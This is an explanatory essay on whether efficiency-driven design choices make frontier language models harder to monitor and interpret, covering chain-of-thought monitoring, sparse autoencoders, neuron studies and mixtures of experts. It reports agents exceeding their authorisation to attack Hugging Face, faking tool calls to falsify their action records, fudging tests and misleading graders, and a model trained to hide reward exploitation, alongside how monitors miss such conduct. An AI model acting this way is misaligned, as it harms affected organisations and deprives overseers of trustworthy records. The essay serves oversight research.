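# Efficiency-driven architecture choices and the readability of frontier AI models

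## What makes a model readable, and where do efficiency choices come in?

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers set by an automatic training process rather than by people, so its developers can measure what it does far more easily than they can explain how it does it. Readability is the degree to which people, with the tools they have, can tell how a model reaches its outputs. Researchers try to read both the network's internal numbers and the reasoning that recent models write out before they answer. The companies that build the strongest models, often called frontier models, compete to get the most capability from their computing budgets, and some researchers worry that the designs that do this best will be harder to read.

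Models' written reasoning proved useful in investigating an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running AI agents (models that act through tools such as a command line) on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to message one another, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. The investigators reconstructed events largely by tracing messages back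 to the agents that wrote and read them, and looked for motives in the chains of thought. They sampled 100 agents from the hour when the most joined the attack. In their reasoning, 97 showed interest in the program that would score their tasks, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. (An AI model did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it closely.) Agents also often wrote that the attack lay outside their task, which a log of commands would not have shown, but they very rarely held back because of it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

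### How a transformer turns text into more text

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands long. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. In each layer, an attention step first moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how relevant every earlier token is and adds in a weighted mixture of the information at those earlier positions. This is how the numbers for "it" can come to carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. A feed-forward network then transforms the numbers at each position separately.

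The weights are the multipliers in this arithmetic. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the results of the arithmetic on a particular input, so they change from one input to the next.

After the final layer, the model converts the activations at the last position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The software then samples a token by drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the text and starts the next pass.

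Because each token a model writes is added to its input, the model can use its own text as notes. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68. Then it only has to add two numbers it has already written. Mechanically, a chain of thought is just this kind of note-taking. Developers use reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, to get "reasoning models" to write long notes before they answer or act.

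The notes do something that the layers cannot do alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that information inside a transformer only ever moves upwards. Attention can reach back to earlier tokens, but what it picks up there has come from the layers below, so each step of computing still climbs the stack. The one way from the top back to the bottom is through a sampled token. If a model has $L$ layers and writes $n$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of steps from question to answer is therefore

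$$(n+1)\times L$$

layers long. With 80 layers and no notes, that is 80. With 1,000 tokens of notes it is 80,080, and at 1,000 points along the way everything that goes back down has to fit through a single token, a choice among 100,000 or so possibilities (about 17 bits). A layer's activations can hold vastly more. Researchers call the longest chain that avoids readable text a system's opaque serial depth.

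An ordinary transformer has to write some of its work down to complete a task that needs enough steps in sequence. Korbak and colleagues think people can understand this text by default, because a model that has learned from huge amounts of human writing tends to use words the way people do. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this, and a model could in principle use the same tokens as a private code. The need to write work down also applies only to long sequences of steps. A single layer does an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel, and none of that has to appear in text.

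### Internals, written reasoning and what an overseer can use

Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. A developer can record every activation of its own model, but working out what the numbers mean is difficult. One common approach looks for features, which are properties of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents as directions in its activations.

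Investigators can read a model's reasoning without reading its internals at all, as happened in the Hugging Face case. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model whose reasoning the investigators could quote at length. They could not query the model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. Henry concludes that the model's internals went unread, which doesn't mean they were unreadable. That seems right, but it doesn't show that reading them would have worked. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought, conditions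 that fairly describe this incident.

Monitorability is a more practical notion. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines it as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The chain of thought is only one part of that evidence, but currently a very valuable one. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI also believes, according to the passage Henry quotes from its incident report, that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own reconstruction,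 and METR's remit did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

How monitorable a model is depends on the reader as well as the text, and a transcript whose individual lines are in plain enough English can still be too much for whoever has to read it. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found that it made errors, often missed the most important findings and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case it described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that the change was malicious. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator,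 called the AI analysis "often missing key details, wrong, overconfidant, or really hard to understand".

Faithfulness is a stricter standard than monitorability. It requires a chain of thought to accurately reflect the computation that produced the answer, and models often fail to meet it. The post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* summarises earlier experiments in which models were given a hint towards a wrong answer, and often followed the hint and concealed its influence. In those cases, the written argument is a rationalisation of an answer the model reached by other means.

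But an overseer rarely needs the whole computation. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a model that had to repair some code, noted that the tests checked only one function, and wrote that it could "fudge" them by making that function always return true. Those few sentences are very strong evidence of cheating, even though they leave out nearly everything the network computed on the way to its plan. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argues more generally that faithfulness to every cognitive step is a very high bar, and recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning instead of as the model's account of itself.

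Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the scratchpad may show misbehaviour. A model may *need* to write in order to do the task, or it may merely have a *propensity* to write. Necessity is a much stronger reason, because a model that plans a sabotage too complicated to carry out without notes has to leave some trace of the plan, though it might still disguise it. A habit of thinking aloud could disappear with the next round of training. The hint experiments rely mainly on propensity, because taking a hint requires almost no work. It is an open question how many of the seriously dangerous things a model could do are hard enough to require notes.

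In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents also tampered with their own record. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they developed a way to fake tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. Henry takes this as a warning about any monitor that reads what agents write, but METR's details suggest a narrower warning about records of what agents do. The agents put their effort into falsifying the record of their *actions* and showed little interest in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen that too. In one transcript, an agent apparently ran a command that should have returned "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent celebrated the successful fake in its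 chain of thought. METR isn't sure why the agents left their reasoning alone. One of its guesses is that OpenAI's models may have learned that nobody scores their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them.

### What efficiency means to a developer

Before a model learns to follow instructions, it learns to predict text, and the standard measure of success is its loss. For a text of $N$ tokens,

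$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A design is more efficient than another if it reaches a lower loss, or higher scores on tests of ability, for the same expense.

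Running a model takes compute, memory and time, as does training it, and a design can save one while wasting another. Training an ordinary transformer takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text, which for a frontier model keeps a very large number of chips busy for months. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token. Attention also needs memory because the software stores activations for every earlier token, and long documents fill it up. Tokens are generated one after another, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 10,000 forward passes in a row, and adding chips does little to reduce the delay.

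This makes the chain of thought an obvious place to economise. A developer that gets the same answer from a tenth of the text uses less computing power and responds to customers faster. But this saving can conflict with readability, even in a model with a conventional architecture. OpenAI's evaluations found that models were easier to monitor when they thought for longer, and Korbak and colleagues warn that a training penalty on length might cause a model to skip important steps.

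The general worry can be set out as four premises.

1. Developers choose the designs and training methods that give them the most capability for their budget.
2. Some of those choices make models less readable.
3. When models are less readable, people find it harder to check whether they are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the aims that their developers intended.
4. A developer that gives up the gain falls behind its rivals, so none can easily give it up alone.

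The first is nearly a truism about competitive firms, though companies do sometimes pay for other things, including safety. The second is an empirical claim about particular designs. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that monitoring could quickly become much harder if networks feed activations back into themselves, or if agents communicate through activations instead of words. This is a forecast, and it doesn't cover the many efficiency-driven designs that do neither.

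The third premise would matter less if developers had another way to be confident of a model's aims. They don't yet, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which is why the UK institute puts such weight on oversight, including the ability to understand an incident afterwards. On the fourth premise, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's prediction that executives will have to abandon faithful chains of thought or fall behind, and that most will abandon them. Mowshowitz is less convinced that the technology is heading that way, and thinks keeping faithful chains would be worth substantial extra computing even for purely competitive reasons.

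### Less readable by design, or only more capable?

The claim that efficient choices reduce readability can mean two different things. One is that a new model's design lets it do work internally that the old design would have pushed into text. For example, a network that sends its activations through the same layers several times before each token gains serial steps without writing anything, and it would do so even if it scored no better than its predecessor. The other is that the new model may be an ordinary transformer that is stronger, so it can do a sum internally that the old one had to write out. This would also happen if its developer had reached the same strength with more data or a bigger budget.

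Both routes appear to be real. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity in the base model and some architectural changes each let a model solve more without a chain of thought. This ability is an imperfect proxy for monitorability, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues also suggest that the continued scaling of systems and changes in training might erode monitorability.

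To separate the effect of design from that of capability, one would compare equally capable models with different designs. If the difference in readability disappears, the design did not cause it. The models must be matched on their scores when both can write as much as they like, because matching them on problems solved without writing would remove part of the difference being measured. Clean comparisons are hard to find because developers usually change the architecture, data and training together between releases.

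Efficiency can also reduce readability indirectly. A cheaper design may hide nothing itself but let a developer train a stronger model on the same budget, and the stronger model then writes less. Returning to the old design would help only by making the model weaker, so the choice is between a less capable model and better tools for reading a strong one. If the design itself is opaque, the developer can instead switch to a more readable one and give up the savings.

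## Does scale make a network's internals harder to read?

A developer that keeps its strongest model needs tools for reading its internals, and researchers disagree about how hard that is. Since 2022, the usual explanation for the difficulty has been that training packs more features into a network's activations than there are dimensions. This packing is a kind of efficiency, so competition should favour it if the explanation is right. But in October and November 2026, several researchers reported that the basic units of large language models are much easier to understand than this explanation implies.

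### Three features in two dimensions

A layer's activations at one position in the text are a list of $m$ numbers, or a point in a space with $m$ dimensions. If every feature had its own dimension, a researcher could read the features one by one, but the network could represent only $m$ of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used very small networks to show how training overcomes this limit through superposition. In superposition, the network gives features directions that are not at right angles, which lets it store more features than it has dimensions but makes them overlap somewhat.

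The smallest case has three features in two dimensions. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the same point, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To store an input, the network adds up the arrows of the features that are present. To read feature $i$ back, it takes the dot product of the stored point with $w_i$. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is $\cos 120° = -0.5$. So if only feature 1 is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and the readings become 1, 0 and 0, matching the input.

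The readings become inaccurate when two features are present together. If features 1 and 2 are present, their readings are $1-0.5=0.5$ each, and the reading for feature 3 is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output still shows which two features are present, but at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and every reading is 0.

Whether the packing is worth it depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, and measure the squared error. A network that stores features 1 and 2 at right angles and ignores feature 3 makes an error of 1 whenever feature 3 is present, so its average error is $p$. The packed network makes an error of $0.25+0.25=0.5$ when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, so its average error is

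$$0.5\times 3p^2(1-p)+3p^3 = 1.5p^2+1.5p^3.$$

For features that appear 1% of the time, this is about 0.00015, against 0.01 for the network that ignores one of them. At $p=0.5$ the packed network does slightly worse, and the break-even point is about 0.46. Most properties a text could have are absent from most texts, so a language model's features are usually far below the break-even point, where packing works better. Elhage and colleagues also found that a network can compute with packed features without unpacking them first.

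Someone reading the activations can no longer assign a single meaning to each number. In the example, the first coordinate is −0.5 when only feature 2 is present and also when only feature 3 is.

### What width does to the overlap

Larger models usually have more dimensions, which makes the packing less crowded. If $\nu$ arrows of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, with $\nu$ greater than $m$, at least one pair must overlap by

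$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}}$$

or more. For three arrows in two dimensions this is 0.5, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. When there are far more arrows than dimensions, the bound approaches $1/\sqrt m$, which is only about 0.016 for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that this geometry helps explain why larger models predict text better. They trained toy networks like the one above, with up to 10,240 features, and controlled the amount of packing with a training setting called weight decay. With little packing, the error came from the features the network left out, so it depended on how common those features were. With heavy packing, the error came from the overlaps. The squared overlap shrinks as $1/m$, and the loss shrank at the same rate for a wide range of feature frequencies. At the same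 width, networks with more superposition had lower losses.

They then looked at four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the matrix that converts the final activations into token probabilities. The mean squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91}$, so doubling the width nearly halved it.

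This is decent evidence that superposition is efficient, and Liu and colleagues suggest that developers encourage it so that small models can match larger ones. A developer who did so would choose more overlap to save compute. But the result doesn't show that scale makes models less readable, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether anyone could explain the models. If anything, any two features interfere with each other less in a wider model, though a wider model probably also has more features. Tokens are also the easiest features to locate, since each has its own row in a known matrix, and the toy networks have no transformer layers. Liu and colleagues note that models between 70 billion and 700 billion weights seem to grow mostly in depth, which their theory doesn't cover.

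### Tools that translate activations

If the features overlap, one remedy is to train a second network to separate them. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, often millions of them, and approximates each activation vector as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

with a penalty in training that keeps nearly all the strengths $f_i$ at zero. Given enough stored points from the example above, a good sparse autoencoder would find the three arrows. Researchers then look at the texts for which a given $f_i$ is large and try to name the feature. (Others try to reduce the overlap in the model itself, by training networks in which most weights are zero or by choosing activation functions designed for readability.)

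*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points to cases where sparse autoencoders and several other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. A feature with a sensible name is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is right until someone shows that the same method doesn't find equally sensible features in an untrained network.

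An attribution graph also traces how features affect one another. The method in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds a "replacement model" by swapping the original model's neurons for more interpretable components, then maps how strongly each feature influences later features and the output. Anthropic used such a graph to study Claude Opus 4.6 solving an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", from a calculation the model had made before it called the tool, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output. The graph explains this answer, but each graph covers only one completion, takes a trained researcher to interpret, and describes the original model only to the extent that the replacement behaves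 like it.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) give up this mechanical detail in exchange for plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model that they want to study. One copy takes a single activation vector $h$ and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The other sees only the description and has to produce a vector $\hat h$ as close as possible to the original. Training rewards the pair for a high fraction of variance explained:

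$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average vector $\bar h$ scores 0. The paper's NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Descriptions can score well without being true or even legible. The researchers first train both copies on text summaries from another Claude model, because in some early runs without this step the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. To check for hidden codes, they also paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. Either change lowered the score only a little, so most of the information seems to be in what the words mean.

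NLAs have revealed things that the models did not write. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a program, but it used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". Its written output gave no reason, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it.

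The team edited the descriptions to check that they reflect something the model uses. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose second line would normally end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd.

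*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a harder test. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the software that scores models during training, and to conceal this. The hidden motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time on a model with a single planted secret.

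NLAs also produce false descriptions. These often quote phrases that don't appear in the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found broad themes more reliable than specific details. They trust a claim more if it recurs across several tokens, and try to confirm it by other methods. They can check claims about the input against the input itself, but they have no such record of the model's reasoning.

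### The case that neurons were readable all along

All these tools assume that a network's neurons are poor units for interpreting it. A neuron is a part of a feed-forward network that computes a single number. When it is active, it adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the list of activations that runs through the layers. Early attempts to interpret neurons in language models went badly. In 2023, Anthropic had a rater score explanations of neurons in a small one-layer model, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI used language models to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

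Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks the field drew the wrong lesson. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Each neuron is treated as two "poles", one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. By the audits' estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The essay also reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

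On this view, much of what looked like a jumble of unrelated concepts was ordinary generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily mistake it for an arbitrary mixture.

Cammarata's other main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly legible, though smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Designers had introduced the architectural improvements to help deep layers learn, and in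 this case they also made the network more readable. This is a clear exception to the idea that improving a network's performance makes it harder to read, though an image classifier is very different from a frontier language model.

The 90% figure is rough, because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay informal.

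Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, reports more systematic tests on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert neurons to zero on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a neuron for Colorado will rarely fire on random text. In a harder test, a model predicted each neuron's activation token by token. Replacing a deleted neuron's strong activations with these predictions undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons do have multiple unrelated functions.

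In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, reached a similar view by a different method. Earlier researchers had mostly studied which texts make a neuron fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap studied what the neuron contributes to the output when it does. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron makes the token "John" more likely both in text about the author of the fourth Gospel and in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

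This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons were mostly related to the fact, so a patient reader could still follow them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer some encouragement in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a model's computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control one behaviour.

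Clean neurons and superposition can exist in the same model. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and all of them write to a running list of a few thousand numbers, so their patterns have to overlap there. The new work disputes the claim that a neuron is an arbitrary bundle of features. If it is right, researchers can skip the dictionary and study the neurons directly.

### What happens as models grow

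Most of these studies examine one or two models, so they can't show a trend. The most direct evidence on scale comes from a short post by a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group took 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion weights, and measured how many neurons each had to keep active on a token if its loss was to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of conventional models, the larger ones needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the *number* of neurons went up in every family:

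| Family | Sizes (weights) | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

So a larger model has more to explain for each token, even if every neuron is perfectly clear. The work grows more slowly than the model does, and AI agents can do much of it, but 286,000 neurons for a single token is far more than a person could inspect. These counts measure how much there is to read, not how hard each neuron is to understand. The group plans to test the 90% claim separately.

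The NLA results don't suggest that stronger models are harder to describe, either. Opus 4.6 is the most capable of the three Claude models. Its NLA had the lowest reconstruction score throughout training but did best on four of the five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading this as a comparison across scale, because the three NLAs had different training budgets.

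The neuron studies used open models, so they leave the leading companies' models untested. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), published under a pseudonym, points out that nobody outside those companies knows whether the methods work on their secret architectures. It says much of the work should carry over, perhaps until fully recurrent designs become the norm. So far, there seems to be clearer evidence that scale gives researchers more to read than that it makes the reading harder.

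### Can reading activations replace reading text?

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. AISI's pre-deployment tests also suggest that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, so the question of whether another method could replace visible reasoning is becoming more urgent.

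The best argument for examining a model's internals is that its chain of thought contains only what it writes. Henry argues that a model that behaves differently when watched can defeat a test of its behaviour, but doesn't obviously defeat a reading of its computation. Some evidence supports this. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, NLA descriptions indicated that it treated the situation as a test 16% of the time, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% on ordinary conversations. Nearly all of this would have been missed by reading only the chain of thought.

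In one of Anthropic's tests, however, which gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it. The researchers had applied the NLA to only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long, so they could easily have missed the relevant passage. But the NLA's descriptions contained no sign of the suspicion even right beside the words stating it. An activation vector comes from one layer at one token, and any particular vector may not contain a thought that takes a sentence to write. An NLA's output also depends on the choice of layer. In the audit of the model with the hidden motive, descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer included some of the model's specific habits but not the motive behind them.

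Compute is another obstacle. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and its developers find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were millions of tokens long. Describing every token of a one-million-token transcript at a single layer would take about 500 million tokens.

Some methods need less compute. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, and a developer could run one on every token. Neurons can also serve as detectors without any training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. But someone has to decide in advance what such a detector should look for. Nobody would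 have thought to build a detector for faked tool calls before agents started faking them. A chain of thought can reveal a plan that nobody anticipated, and it takes almost no extra compute because the model has already written it to do the task.

For now it makes sense to use both, and Korbak and colleagues recommend chain-of-thought monitoring alongside existing safety methods. A developer can monitor the written reasoning all the time and keep the resource-intensive tools for audits before release, or for passages where the reasoning and the actions don't match. This works only while models keep writing down the important parts of their reasoning. If they stop, the developer will have to choose between detectors for known problems and descriptions that are too resource-intensive to run on everything and too often wrong to trust on their own.

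## Do expert routing and cheaper attention hide what a model computes?

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model on which Tigges and colleagues tested whether neurons are readable, has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, a design that has become the usual way to build very large language models because it saves so much arithmetic. Some developers also replace most of a model's attention with a mechanism that needs less compute. Both changes affect parts of the network that interpretability researchers study. Mixtures of experts seem to make individual neurons easier to describe but their effects harder to trace. There is much less evidence about how replacing attention affects interpretability.

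### How a mixture of experts saves compute

In an ordinary "dense" transformer, each layer has one feed-forward network, and every token goes through all of it. A mixture of experts has many smaller feed-forward networks instead, called experts, and a router that determines which of them run. The router is a small matrix that turns a token's activations $x$ into one score $s_i$ for each expert. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. It converts their scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and mixes the experts' outputs $E_i(x)$ in those proportions:

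$$y=\sum_{i\in A} g_i\,E_i(x),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in A}e^{s_j}},$$

where $A$ is the set of chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts with 10 million weights each and runs two of them per token. If a token's scores for the four experts are 2, 1, 0 and −1, experts 1 and 2 run. Their shares are $e^2/(e^2+e^1)\approx 0.73$ and 0.27, so the output is 73% of what expert 1 produces plus 27% of what expert 2 produces. Only 20 million of the layer's 40 million weights are active, so at about two operations per weight, the layer does about 40 million operations on this token instead of 80 million. The next token may go to experts 3 and 4, so all four have to stay in memory.

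*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives a small-scale example, comparing a dense model with 103.5 million weights to a standard mixture of experts with 363.7 million, which ran 38 of its 768 tiny experts in each layer. The mixture needed only about 3% more arithmetic per token. After 10 billion tokens of training, its loss was 2.22, against 2.45 for the dense model (a perplexity of about 9.2 instead of 11.6), a gain that developers would be reluctant to give up.

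### Are experts easier to read than dense layers?

If the router sends tax law and Latin poetry to different experts, features for the two can share directions without interfering. This is a good theoretical reason to expect less interference between features in experts than in dense layers.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compares toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. One network was dense, and the others split the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts packed fewer features into each dimension. But the dense network reproduced its inputs more accurately, because superposition let it store more features, and the gap shrank only as the number of experts grew. All the networks had the same total number of weights, but developers care more about compute. For the same compute, a mixture-of-experts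 model can have several times as many weights, so it may not have to give up accuracy to reduce superposition.

Chess is a useful test for slightly larger models, since the position on the board is known after every move. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained eight-layer models on written records of games. For each of many facts about the board, they found the internal feature that predicted it best, and averaged these scores to get a measure called coverage. They also measured how well the features together could reconstruct the board. All the models had the same number of active weights:

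| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |

The standard mixture was easier to read than the dense model and predicted the games equally well. Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X, a modified mixture, to be readable. Its experts use a ReLU, which sets most of their neurons to exactly zero, and its router favours the experts with the fewest active neurons. The ReLU accounts for nearly all the improvement in reconstruction. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model, which may have affected the results. Monet, another mixture designed to have readable experts, did worse than the dense model, so splitting a network into experts doesn't guarantee a benefit.

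*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of models that people actually use. It tests whether each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, can be detected in 12 language models from a single neuron, then from 2, 4 and so on up to 64. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept. One was often enough in the mixtures of experts, whereas the dense models usually needed several. The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of them, had neurons more dedicated to single concepts than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%. Extra weights don't seem to explain the result, because OLMoE, with 7 billion weights of which 1 billion are active, did better than a dense 7-billion-weight model from the same family.

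The method probably exaggerates the difference, though. Each expert was tested only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. The reported score also came from the best expert in the best layer, and a mixture-of-experts model has many more networks to search than a dense model.

Herbst and colleagues also argue that researchers can interpret whole experts. They had an AI model write a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts, and most labels did well when another model used them to pick out text on which the expert was active. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

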